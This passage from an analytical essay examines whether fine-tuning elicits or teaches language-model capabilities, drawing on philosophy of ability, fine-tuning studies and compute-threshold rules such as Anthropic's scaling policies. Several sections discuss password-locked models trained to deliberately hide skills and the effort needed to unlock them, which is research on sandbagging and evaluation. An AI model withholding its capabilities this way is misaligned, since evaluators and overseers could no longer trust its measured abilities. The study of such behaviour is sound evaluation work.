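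Parity is also much easier to learn if the training data include intermediate steps, according to both *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026). If a demonstration includes a running tally, the network has to combine only two bits at a time. But a person who writes the tally for a hidden subset must know which bits belong to it, so the demonstrations reveal the subset, which is the hard part to learn.

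### The data that language tasks need

Gradient descent does not fail on language in this way, as today's models show, but an evaluator would need far more data than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Heneka and colleagues estimate that pre-training usually takes between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ tokens. The ordinary instruction-tuning run described earlier used 1,030 examples. Even at 500 tokens each, those examples total about half a million tokens, roughly 1/200,000 of the low end of that range.

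Clever training could reduce this difference, but probably not remove it. A network that has learned to add can work out sums it has never seen, but it can't work out that *chien* means "dog". Vocabulary, irregular verbs and facts about the world are largely arbitrary associations, like the entries in the memorisation test, so the network has to get them from the data. A random network fine-tuned on a thousand translations would not have learned most of the words in a new text.

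### Which version of premise 3 survives

With unlimited data and compute, premise 3 is true of every task that today's models perform. It is less certain for every task that some setting of the weights can perform. For example, someone could build a network by hand to compute the parity of a secret set of 100 bits, but nobody without the secret could feasibly train a random network to match it by ordinary methods. Unlimited compute might make this training possible, but none of the theorems above guarantees it for networks in general. The objection does not need such cases.

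If fine-tuning means training on a few thousand examples or training a small adapter, premise 3 is false for most of the capabilities evaluators care about. No experiment described here comes close to producing a competent translator or programmer from random weights at that scale. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who counts any amount of fine-tuning as elicitation, but an evaluator who allows only realistic amounts does not have to credit a random network with every capability.

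An evaluator may still have to credit a random network with a few very easy capabilities, such as giving the same answer to every question or reciting a very short table.

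## Having an ability and being able to acquire it

A random network can learn a very short table from a few examples, so even an evaluator who allows only brief fine-tuning seems committed to saying that the network already had the ability to reproduce the table. It plainly did not, and limiting training more strictly may not solve the problem. Successful training might show only that a network can acquire an ability, not that it already has it. If so, premise 2 fails whenever fine-tuning supplies the ability, whether the amount of fine-tuning is small or large.

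### Two kinds of potential

Aristotle draws this distinction in *On the Soul*, where he separates three senses in which someone may be "a knower". A person who has never studied grammar is a knower in the sense that human beings can learn it. A person who has learned grammar is a knower even while thinking about something else. A person who is looking at a letter and recognising it as an A is using the knowledge at that moment.

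The first two people are both only potential knowers, but they become actual knowers in different ways. The untaught person needs instruction to replace ignorance with knowledge, while the grammarian can use the knowledge at will unless something external prevents it. Philosophers now call the untaught person's potential first potentiality and the grammarian's second potentiality.

In Aristotle's view, a builder is not altered in the ordinary sense when he builds a house, and the step from having knowledge to using it "ought not to be called teaching but something else". He adds that the two kinds of potential have no separate names. We may say that either a boy or a grown man could be a general, although the boy would first have to grow up and learn how.

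A random network has first potentiality for translating French, because networks of its kind can learn to do it. The locked model has second potentiality for programming, because it programs well as soon as someone types the password. Fine-tuning changes the weights in both cases, so we can't tell elicitation from teaching by checking whether the model has changed. Curing a pianist's stage fright changes her too, but it doesn't teach her to play. Fine-tuning that unlocks a locked model is more like curing stage fright than giving piano lessons.

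The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *Fourth Lecture. Determinism and Mind*, shows what goes wrong if we ignore the distinction. A standard principle of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, is

◇◇*p* → ◇*p*

where ◇ means "it is possible that". If it is possible that something is possible, then it is possible. Kenny argues that the principle is false of abilities. The only plausible meaning he can find for "I can can do *x*" is "I can acquire the ability to do *x*". He imagines a job application that asks "Can you speak Russian?" An applicant who knows no Russian reasons that he could learn it, applies the principle, and answers yes. The trivialization argument makes the same move when it goes from "training could make this network able to translate" to "this network is able to translate".

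In *Fourth Lecture. The Origin of the Soul*, Kenny defines the mind as a capacity to acquire intellectual abilities, or "a capacity for capacities". Knowing English is an ability, and speaking it exercises that ability. A baby has a mind because it can acquire such abilities, although it has not acquired them yet.

He also separates an ability from its vehicle, the part or feature that enables its possessor to exercise it. His example in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain* (2013) is a car that can slow down because it has brakes. For a language model, the vehicle would be some arrangement of the weights. The locked model must contain such an arrangement for programming, or the password would have no effect. A random network has no such arrangement for French, even if it has as many weights as a network that translates well.

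### Potentials for further potentials

Barbara Vetter's *Potentiality* (2015) takes the idea of a capacity for capacities further. For Vetter, potentialities are properties of individual objects, and in her earlier thesis, *Potentiality and Possibility* (2010), they include both the fragility of a glass and a person's ability to play the piano. Some are iterated, which means that they are potentialities to acquire further potentialities. Martin Pickup (2016), in *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality*, summarises her terms. A once-iterated potentiality is simply a potentiality for *p*, such as playing the piano. A twice-iterated one is a potentiality to have a potentiality for *p*, as when someone could learn to play. Its immediate manifestation is the ability to play, and its ultimate manifestation is the playing. If *P*¹ stands for a potentiality of the simplest kind, the general rule is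 that

*x* has *P*ⁿ⁺¹ for *p* if *x* has *P*¹ for coming to have *P*ⁿ for *p*.

Vetter uses these chains to explain possibility in general. According to *Ch. 6 Possibility*, a reading-group handout on her book, she counts something as possible if some object has a potentiality for it, iterated any number of times. This definition is reasonable because a theory of possibility should include even remote possibilities. An evaluator who permits unlimited fine-tuning defines capability in much the same way, but the definition works badly there. "It is possible for this network to end up translating French" is true of every sufficiently large network, so it doesn't distinguish one from another.

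Counting the steps in a chain would not give evaluators a cutoff, because the number of steps depends on which intermediate states we choose to call abilities, and training moves through those states gradually. We could describe the training of a randomly initialized network as one step, from no French to fluent French, or as two steps, in which pre-training produces a model that can easily learn to translate and fine-tuning turns it into a translator.

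The network may not even have the potential by itself. Vetter also recognises joint potentialities, which several objects have together, such as a particular key and a particular door. A person who could learn Russian already has a memory and a working capacity to learn. In ordinary fine-tuning, the network has its weights and architecture, but an outside program calculates every change to the weights and an outside dataset determines what those changes should achieve. The potential to become a translator therefore belongs to the network, the training program and the data together.

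### Which facts stay fixed

David Lewis's *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) gives a more flexible account of ability than one that sorts abilities into two kinds and asks which kind a model has. Lewis proposes that to say something can happen is to say that it is compossible with certain facts, meaning that it could be true together with them. Context determines which facts count, though sometimes not precisely enough.

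Lewis says that he can speak Finnish and an ape can't, because his larynx and nervous system allow it and the ape's do not. But he also can't speak Finnish, because he has never learned it. Both statements about him are true because the first considers only facts about his anatomy, while the second also takes into account his lack of training. He adds that words such as "ability", "capacity" and "potentiality" are ambiguous in the same way, so using one of them instead of "can" does not remove the ambiguity.

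He uses the example to deal with a puzzle about Tim, who travels back to 1920 and lies in wait the following year to shoot his grandfather. Tim can kill him, because he has a good rifle and a clear line of fire, but Tim also can't, because his grandfather lived until 1957. Lewis replies that we may include the later facts or leave them out, but we must not switch between the two and then complain of a contradiction.

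The trivialization argument involves a similar switch. A random network can translate French if we hold only its architecture fixed, because training could reach weights that would make it do so, but it can't if we hold its current weights fixed too. The argument supports its conclusion in the first sense, but the conclusion is absurd only in the second. Someone could therefore accept that random networks "can" do everything in the architectural sense, just as Lewis accepts that he can speak Finnish. But fine-tuning results would then no longer be evidence about the weights, which are what evaluators want to know about.

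Holding the weights fixed gives sensible answers in most of the test cases. The locked model can program, since a prompt containing the password is enough. The random network can't translate, and the arbitrary-table model couldn't recite its table before it was trained to. Evaluators still have to decide what a prompt may contain, because the untrained model might be able to look up every number if the prompt included the whole table.

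Suppose no prompt gets the base model to solve school mathematics problems reliably, but fine-tuning on fifty examples does. If we hold the weights fixed, the base model lacks the capability, and its success after fine-tuning is at most indirect evidence about what it had before. This is roughly Harding and Sharadin's position. An evaluator who finds it too strict might hold only some facts about the weights fixed. One such rule would let the weights change as long as what the model has learned stays the same, but this assumes that we can already tell learning from elicitation. Another would let the weights change only a little, and we would then need a measure of "a little". Lewis's account allows such rules but doesn't help us choose one.

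Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes Lewis's "compossible" to mean logically compatible, and objects that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it. Nothing in logic prevents an untrained person from producing a perfect Finnish sentence by accident. The objection applies directly to language models. Even an untrained network assigns a correct translation some tiny probability, so producing one is compatible with its exact weights.

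Premise 1 already avoids this problem because it requires reliable success. Kenny never remembers whether "seize" is spelled with *ei* or *ie*, so he tosses a coin. He sometimes spells the word correctly, but he can't spell it, because he doesn't get it right reliably. A language model's weights and sampling rule fix the probability of every output to a given prompt, so they also determine whether the model succeeds reliably on that prompt. The random network does not succeed reliably.

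### Can a rock run a program?

Philosophers of mind have had a similar dispute about computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. He was arguing against the view that having a mind consists in running the right program. If a rock runs every program, that view implies that rocks have minds.

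Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out how the argument works. Take a machine that alternates between states A and B, and a rock observed for seven minutes. The rock changes slightly all the time and is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its conditions during the successive minutes *s*₁ to *s*₇. Now define

*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇
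*b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

and let *a* stand for A and *b* for B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through ABABABA, exactly as the machine would. The same method works for any machine of this kind that takes no input. John Searle argued in 1990 for a similar conclusion, with the example that his wall implements the word processor WordStar under a suitable interpretation.

Chalmers replies that the mapping has to do more than match one run. If the machine's rule says that state A leads to B, the rock must go from *a* to *b* reliably, even if conditions around it differ slightly. The rock must also have the right transitions for states that never came up. If the rule says that C leads to D, the rock would have to go to the D state if someone put it in the C state. Putnam's mapping doesn't guarantee that the rock meets either requirement.

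Chalmers himself shows that this reply needs strengthening. An object that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets both requirements for every machine that takes no input. For machines with inputs and outputs, an object must at least respond correctly to each input, but odd cases remain. For example, a device that always outputs zero and records its inputs would, with a dial added, count as implementing a machine that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero whatever the result.

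Chalmers solves this by describing a machine's state as a list of parts, each of which changes according to the others, and requiring a separate region of the object for each part. A false implementation would then have to grow at every step. With only three parts, it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. He accepts that such an object is still logically possible and that his account needs a further condition to exclude it.

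The dispute resembles the one about fine-tuning. Allowing any mapping makes one property universal, and allowing any amount of training does the same for the other. In both cases, a person also supplies much of what the object appears to achieve. Putnam has to work out the machine's sequence of states before he can assign them to the rock, and the person who fine-tunes a model on an arbitrary table has to supply the numbers.

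Training changes the network, whereas Putnam's rock stays the same and only its description changes. After enough training on sums, a network adds correctly on new sums and would have given different answers to different questions, so it meets the kind of requirement that Chalmers uses to deny that the rock computes. The trained network really can add. The remaining dispute is whether it had that ability before training, and a better definition of implementation can't settle that. Training also takes resources and can fail, as it does on parity, while a mapping of Putnam's kind is always available.

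The parallel is closest when part of the network stays frozen. In the experiments that trained only the embeddings and output matrix of a randomly initialized transformer, the new encoding assigned useful roles to computations that the inner layers already performed, somewhat as Putnam's mapping assigns roles to the states of a rock. Unlike that mapping, the encoding also worked on inputs not used in training. The complete network really could add, but it was unclear how much of that ability lay in the frozen layers.

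Some philosophers doubt that unrealised cases matter. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers without defending Putnam's full conclusion, and Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's doubt that blocking an idle part of a system could change its conscious experience. Maudlin's doubt has some force for claims about experience at a given moment, but much less for claims about capability, because saying that a model can add means saying what it would do with sums nobody has given it.

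### A reminder, a refresher course and years of study

Three people fail to solve a quadratic equation. Anna uses the formula every week but has gone blank, and she finishes the problem as soon as someone mentions the square root. Ben learned the method at school twenty years ago and needs a two-week course. Carl is four years old and will need years of mathematics.

It seems that Anna had the ability and Carl did not. Carl has only first potentiality. Anna doesn't fit Aristotle's description perfectly, because she could not use her knowledge at will during the lapse. But the reminder removed an obstacle rather than teaching her the method.

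The time needed is a sign of this difference, not the difference itself. A stranger could teach Anna a telephone number she has never heard in the minute she needs for her reminder. A pianist with a broken wrist may need months before she can play again, but she needs no lessons. Similarly, teaching a base model five arbitrary pairs might take less training than eliciting its ability to answer worksheets instead of continuing them.

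Ben is the difficult case. He may remember how to rearrange an equation, half remember the formula and no longer know when to use it. The course revives some of this and teaches the rest again, perhaps within a single exercise. We could say that he has a weakened form of the ability, or that he has lost it but kept much of what it requires. Aristotle's distinction allows either description, and for Lewis the answer would depend on why we were asking. An employer who needs equations solved this afternoon should say that Ben can't solve them, while a college deciding which course he should take might reasonably say that he can.

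In school mathematics, the base model is more like Ben than Anna or Carl. It may be able to do the separate steps without reliably combining them, and fine-tuning may simultaneously change its format, its choice of steps and its accuracy. The random network is like Carl but has less to build on, and we can say it lacks the skill because training would have to put it there. For the base model, we would need to know how much of the skill training added and how much was already there, and the distinction between having an ability and being able to acquire it doesn't give us a way to measure either.

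## Counting the training examples

The simplest way to estimate how much fine-tuning has added to a model is to count the training examples. A model that succeeds after a few examples is judged to have had the capability already, while one that needs a great many is judged to have learned it from them. This is plausible because ten solved problems can show a model what kind of answer the elicitor wants, but are too few to teach it mathematics. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) puts the limit at 650 examples. Such a limit should allow enough data for the model to pick up the task, but too little for it to learn the underlying skill.

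### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the evidence for this cutoff comes from work on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. They reasoned that if pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's capabilities and later training only selects the format, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

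"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 prompts and responses. Three quarters came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others themselves. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its response as good as GPT-4's or better 43 per cent of the time, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65 per cent of the time. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

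More data of the same kind didn't help. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness stayed level. But adding 30 conversations to the main model's 1,000 training examples, which had included none, raised the share of excellent turns in test conversations from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent.

Thirty conversations are unlikely to have taught the model to converse from nothing, so these results are good evidence that pre-training had supplied most of what a usable assistant needs. They are weaker evidence about capabilities in general. The crowd workers chose the response they preferred, and most of the prompts asked for text such as advice, explanations and stories, so a model could do well without being able to solve a difficult problem.

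### From assistants to competition mathematics

In early 2025, two groups extended the argument to hard problems. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong high-school students.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded the questions that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or a smaller Qwen model could already solve, then chose 1,000 of the rest that covered many subjects and mostly had long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised its AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. The score reached 56.7 per cent when a program stopped the model from ending its reasoning too early.

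An automatic grader accepted only 53.6 per cent of the solutions in the training set. Muennighoff and colleagues had allowed wrong solutions because they wanted to show the reasoning process, and the score still nearly doubled. The examples therefore probably did not help mainly by supplying correct mathematics. The researchers hypothesize that the model saw large amounts of reasoning in pre-training, so it already had the ability and fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the same result.

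Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained a model on 817 problems selected from tens of millions, with carefully chosen solutions. Its score rose from 16.5 to 57.1 per cent on AIME and from 79.4 to 94.8 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The researchers propose that a capability has an "elicitation threshold", the amount of training needed to bring it out. They think this threshold depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, rather than on the difficulty of the task itself.

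The paper's best evidence is a comparison with Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and size but poorer pre-training data, especially in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning on the same 817 examples, the older model scored 10.0 per cent on the AIME and 60.4 per cent on MATH500. If the whole skill had come from the examples, the two models' scores should have been much closer.

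The comparison shows that the earlier training mattered, but not that the newer model could already solve the problems. Qwen2.5 may have had only the prerequisites and quickly learned to combine them. Ye and colleagues refer to "prerequisite knowledge" in some places and to latent reasoning capabilities in others.

Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training. Their totals of 817 and 1,000 leave out all the examples used for that training. An evaluator who started counting at the base model would get a much larger number for the same final weights.

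### How many demonstrations unlock a locked model

The locked model avoids the problem of prerequisites because we know it has the complete skill. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

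The strong responses that the locked model learned to give with the password usually came from a version of the same model already trained to do the task well. The poor responses came from a weaker model, first trained to imitate the strong one so that it would at least attempt the task.

They then fine-tuned the locked model on good demonstrations without the password, going through the same demonstrations many times. A single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long responses, but MMLU required a few hundred. The researchers suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a whole program or proof and is easier to memorise.

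The quality of the demonstrations could matter more than the number. The locked model outperformed Llama 7B after training on Llama's demonstrations, which were often wrong, but it stayed below the level it reached with the password, however many demonstrations it received. When the task was to explain mistakes in code, a large gap remained even after training on correct reference explanations. Greenblatt and colleagues closed it by using responses from the strong model they had trained for the task. A low score after many examples may therefore mean that the examples were unsuitable, rather than that the model lacked the skill.

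Recovery also spread to skills that the demonstrations did not cover. Fine-tuning on 512 mathematics problems from a single branch or difficulty level unlocked the others as effectively as a mixed set did. When the researchers locked programming and mathematics in the same model, demonstrations of one usually restored the other too, even if each had its own password. Spread between MMLU subjects was less consistent, and fine-tuning on a subject left out of the locking was not very effective.

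If training on programs restores a model's performance on competition mathematics, that is better evidence of elicitation than the small number of demonstrations. Programs contain few of the methods needed for competition mathematics, so those methods were probably in the weights already.

Skills hidden in other ways might take more examples to unlock. In a further experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks to apply sequences of simple functions to short strings of digits. Some networks learned all the functions before being locked, while others were locked from the start of training. Those locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock, although the total was still small.

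### What the content of the examples contributes

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out that the subject of the examples makes a large difference. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared models fine-tuned on the 1,000 general examples from Zhou and colleagues with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either grade-school mathematics or questions that require several steps of reasoning. Training on the task itself gave far better results. If fine-tuning taught only the style of an assistant, the general examples should have done about as well.

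A supporter can reply that mathematics has its own format. The general examples show a model how to give friendly advice, while the mathematical ones show it how to write out each step before the answer, which might be all it needed to learn. This reply is reasonable, but if "format" includes any pattern of reasoning that improves the score, the hypothesis becomes very hard to test, because its supporters could describe any successful fine-tuning as a change of format.

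The solutions used for competition mathematics contained more than a layout. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five sets of solutions to the same 500 problems, each of a different quality, and the model trained on the best set scored about 15 percentage points higher on the AIME than the one trained on the worst. Training on 100,000 solutions from another dataset, NuminaMath, lowered the score from 16.5 to 6.5 per cent. Many of the good solutions came from stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, and the model might have learned useful habits from them, such as checking each result. The many errors in the data of Muennighoff and colleagues don't rule this out, because a wrong solution can demonstrate that habit as well as a correct one.

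The critics also say that scores on many tasks keep rising well beyond the first few examples, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues report. Muennighoff and colleagues' results seem to count against this but are inconclusive. Training on all 59,000 examples gave an AIME score of 53.3 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent for the chosen 1,000. But with only 30 problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the extra data could have had no effect or a substantial one. The flat ratings that Zhou and colleagues found are no more decisive, because they measured general helpfulness. Both sides may be right, since a single training run can elicit existing capabilities and teach new ones.

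The starting score also depends on how researchers test the model. Using the same Qwen model and the same AIME problems, Muennighoff and colleagues report 26.7 per cent before fine-tuning, while Ye and colleagues report 16.5. The first group took the model's most probable answer and the second averaged over 16 sampled answers, though there may have been other differences. If a bad prompt has lowered the starting score, as the wrong template did for the mathematics model described earlier, a few examples that correct the format will raise it sharply, and researchers may mistake the rise for evidence of a latent reasoning ability.

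Correcting the format still counts as elicitation, but it cannot easily explain all of the gains on the AIME, because a model that solves between a sixth and a quarter of such problems is already giving answers that a program can read.

### One problem and two million answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave almost identical results, 73.6 and 35.9 per cent.

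Another of their problems, which worked about as well, asks for the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. The model must find a constant and then take the cube root of 2,048. It could already do nearly all of this. Before training, 57.8 per cent of its 128 attempts ended in 12.7 or 12.70, which is correct to one decimal place. The answer key gives 12.8, which is slightly wrong. The model can hardly have learned much mathematics from this problem, and certainly not the geometry and number theory on which its scores also improved.

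Wang and colleagues repeated the training on the sail problem with different parts removed or changed. The reward term makes answers that match the key more probable. The variety term pushes the model toward more diverse text and does not use the key. The table gives each run's best score on MATH500, which probably makes all the trained versions look slightly better than they were.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 |
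|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Full training, with 12.8 as the answer | 74.8% |
| Full training, with 12.7 as the answer | 73.4% |
| Reward term only, with 12.8 as the answer | 71.8% |
| Variety term only | 63.4% |
| Full training, with 4 as the answer | 57.0% |
| Full training, with a number the model never guessed | 64.4% |

The variety term alone, with no information about which answers were right, raised the score by 27.4 points in 20 steps, about 70 per cent of the gain from full training. Much of this must have come from correcting the output. Before training, the model responded to one test equation by repeating the word "Highlight" and gave no final answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that better formatting may account for most of the gain from some training problems and a large part of the gain from the full set of 1,209. Training on the sail problem brought a clear further improvement.

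These controls support the claim that the model already had considerable mathematical ability, but they also show how little a count of examples measures. At each step, the training program copied the problem 128 times and sampled eight answers to each copy, for a total of 1,024 answers. The sail run reached its best score in the main comparison, 74.0 per cent, after 1,860 steps. By then the model had produced about 1.9 million answers to the same question. We could count this as one example or as 1.9 million, and almost any limit on the number of examples would allow the first and rule out the second.

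Nor were the later steps wasted. The model almost always got the sail problem right before step 100, yet its average over the six tests rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. For the problem with the 73.6 per cent result, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. An evaluator who recorded only "one example" would miss the difference between stopping early and continuing for a thousand steps. (Whether reinforcement learning of this kind can add abilities, or only makes existing behaviour more frequent, is a separate dispute.)

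The content of a single example can vary as much as the amount of training on it. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem designed to combine several subjects worked better still, and it beat training on larger datasets. Designing such a problem takes a good deal of knowledge, but it still counts as one example.

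Examples also vary in length. The 1,000 examples that Zhou and colleagues used came to about 750,000 tokens. The 200 wikiHow articles made up a fifth of the examples but nearly half of the tokens. Their responses averaged 1,811 tokens, compared with 92 in another group. If only the number of examples is counted, an elicitor can join many short examples into one long one. For example, a request to recite a whole telephone directory, followed by the directory, would count as one demonstration.

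### The limit applied to the four cases

The locked model fits the cutoff well on most tasks, since one or a few demonstrations unlock programming and mathematics. MMLU needs a few hundred, so the cutoff must be at least that high to count all these recoveries as elicitation. A cutoff of 650 would probably be high enough.

The cutoff also gives the right result for the random network on most skills of interest. The network would learn very little French from 650 examples of ordinary length, though the cutoff would still credit it with trivial abilities such as giving the same answer to every question. The cutoff would also need to limit the length of each example, since an elicitor could otherwise pack a large part of pre-training into a few enormous ones.

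With one row per example, the arbitrary table of 1,000 names and numbers exceeds a limit of 650, so the training correctly counts as teaching, although the elicitor could avoid this by putting the whole table into one example. A table with only ten rows stays under the limit without any such trick. Ten examples, repeated often enough, will teach a pre-trained model ten random numbers that it could not have known. The limit would have to be below ten to count this as teaching, but it would then also count the unlocking of MMLU as teaching, even though we know that the model already had the skill.

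One possible repair is to require improvement on questions that were not in the training data. Learning five rows of the table doesn't help with the other five, whereas a few demonstrations in the locking experiments restored performance on thousands of new problems. This requirement would exclude the table, but not every new fact. If an elicitor tells a model once that an invented country has moved its capital to the coast, the model could then answer many questions it had not seen, about the country's ports or the journey from the old capital, although it did not know the fact before. Another repair is to measure how much information each example supplies, but the cutoff would then no longer be a count of examples.

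For the base model on mathematics, the result depends on both the limit and the score required. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general base model without the extra mathematical pre-training. It scored 3.2 per cent on MATH500 before training, 43.6 per cent after training on one problem, 46.4 per cent after four, 53.0 per cent after 16 and 57.2 per cent after 1,209. If a score of 40 per cent counts as being able to do the mathematics, one problem was enough to elicit the capability. If the standard is 55 per cent, 16 problems were too few and 1,209 were enough, which is above the limit of 650. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 40.8 to only 45.8 per cent after training on one problem, and to 43.2 per cent after training on all 1,209. Since it gained less from more problems, we can't judge how much a model learned from the number of examples alone.

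## Fine-tuning compute as a share of pre-training compute

Unlike a count of examples, compute distinguishes a short run on one problem from a long one, because every repetition of an example and every sampled answer takes more arithmetic. So another possible cutoff counts fine-tuning as elicitation if it uses only a small share of the compute used in pre-training. OpenAI relied on this idea when it pointed out that its instruction training had used less than 2 per cent of GPT-3's pre-training compute and data.

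### How to estimate the share

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations. When a network with *N* weights processes one token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2*N* operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4*N* more. Training on *D* tokens therefore costs about

*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The formula is approximate because it leaves out part of the computation in the attention layers. For networks that use only some of their weights on each token, *N* should include only the weights used.

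If fine-tuning adjusts all the weights of the same network, the parameter count *N* cancels and the share is the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pre-training tokens, with repeated tokens counted every time. Despite its small size, a low-rank adapter reduces fine-tuning compute by only about a third, because training still has to run every token through the whole network and trace the error back through it.

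Reinforcement learning takes about 8*N* operations per token, because the model has to generate each answer before it trains on it. The run on the sail problem produced about 1.9 million answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Even at 1,000 tokens per answer, that comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Qwen's developers report pre-training on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.6 × 10²³ operations for a model of this size. The run therefore used about 0.014 per cent as much compute as pre-training, whether we count the one problem or the 1.9 million answers as its examples.

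### Anthropic's 1 per cent

The best-known limit of this kind comes from Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which tied safety precautions to what a model could do. A model was classed as ASL-3 if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously. These abilities counted if the model had them immediately or could gain them through further work costing less than 1 per cent of its total training cost. That work could include prompting, tools and supporting software as well as fine-tuning.

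One of Anthropic's concerns was theft. Anyone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests for less than 1 per cent of the training cost, so refusals should not affect the category. Anthropic wanted the category to describe the model's "underlying knowledge and abilities". A thief could also spend the 1 per cent on teaching the model something new, which would go beyond the latent capability that this phrase seems to describe. Whether an ability was latent or newly taught hardly matters for a security policy, since the resulting model is equally dangerous, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants the same limit to separate elicitation from teaching.

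Anthropic dropped the figure a year later. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) instead requires testers to match the effort the company expects from potential attackers, and explains that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. Testers must use models without safety training and, at a minimum, fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. The policy also calls for a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, measured in calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for their effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July of that year, also sets no share and mentions the 1 per cent only in its list of past changes.

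A limit on compute also doesn't ensure that testers use it well. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says that some evaluations under its first policy lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought this was unlikely to have led it to seriously underestimate capabilities.

### The European Union's one third

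The European Union uses a much larger share to decide when a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider itself, with the duties that the AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The company then has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines that contain this rule are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

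In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) uses the fine-tuning compute threshold to assign responsibility. It treats everything the original provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model. A fine-tuning run above the threshold could therefore make an outside company a provider, while the same run by the original developer would not create a new model, even though the resulting weights and capabilities would be identical.

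The rule accounts for capability indirectly, because the one-third threshold stands in for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains. It is a rough proxy for such a change. The law firm DLA Piper notes on its blog, Technology's Legal Edge, that few current modifications should reach the threshold, but also reports cases in which fine-tuning an open model on a fairly small dataset quickly had a material effect on its capabilities.

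### How much a small share can achieve

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including tool use, prompting methods and choosing among several candidate answers. It estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the technique improves performance as much as multiplying the training compute by five would. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent as much compute as the original training. These figures come from a review of existing results, and techniques such as prompting leave the weights unchanged, so the figures don't show what fine-tuning alone achieves.

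Still, the figures suggest an argument for the cutoff. If an operation of fine-tuning improved the model no more than an operation of pre-training, an extra 1 per cent of compute would give a gain of only 1.01. A gain of 5 from so little compute suggests that the technique uses something the model already has.

The argument is weaker when fine-tuning concentrates on a narrow subject, because almost all the pre-training compute went to other subjects. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the pre-training data concerned a particular branch of chemistry. Fine-tuning on that branch with 1 per cent of the pre-training compute would give the model 100 times as much training in it as pre-training did.

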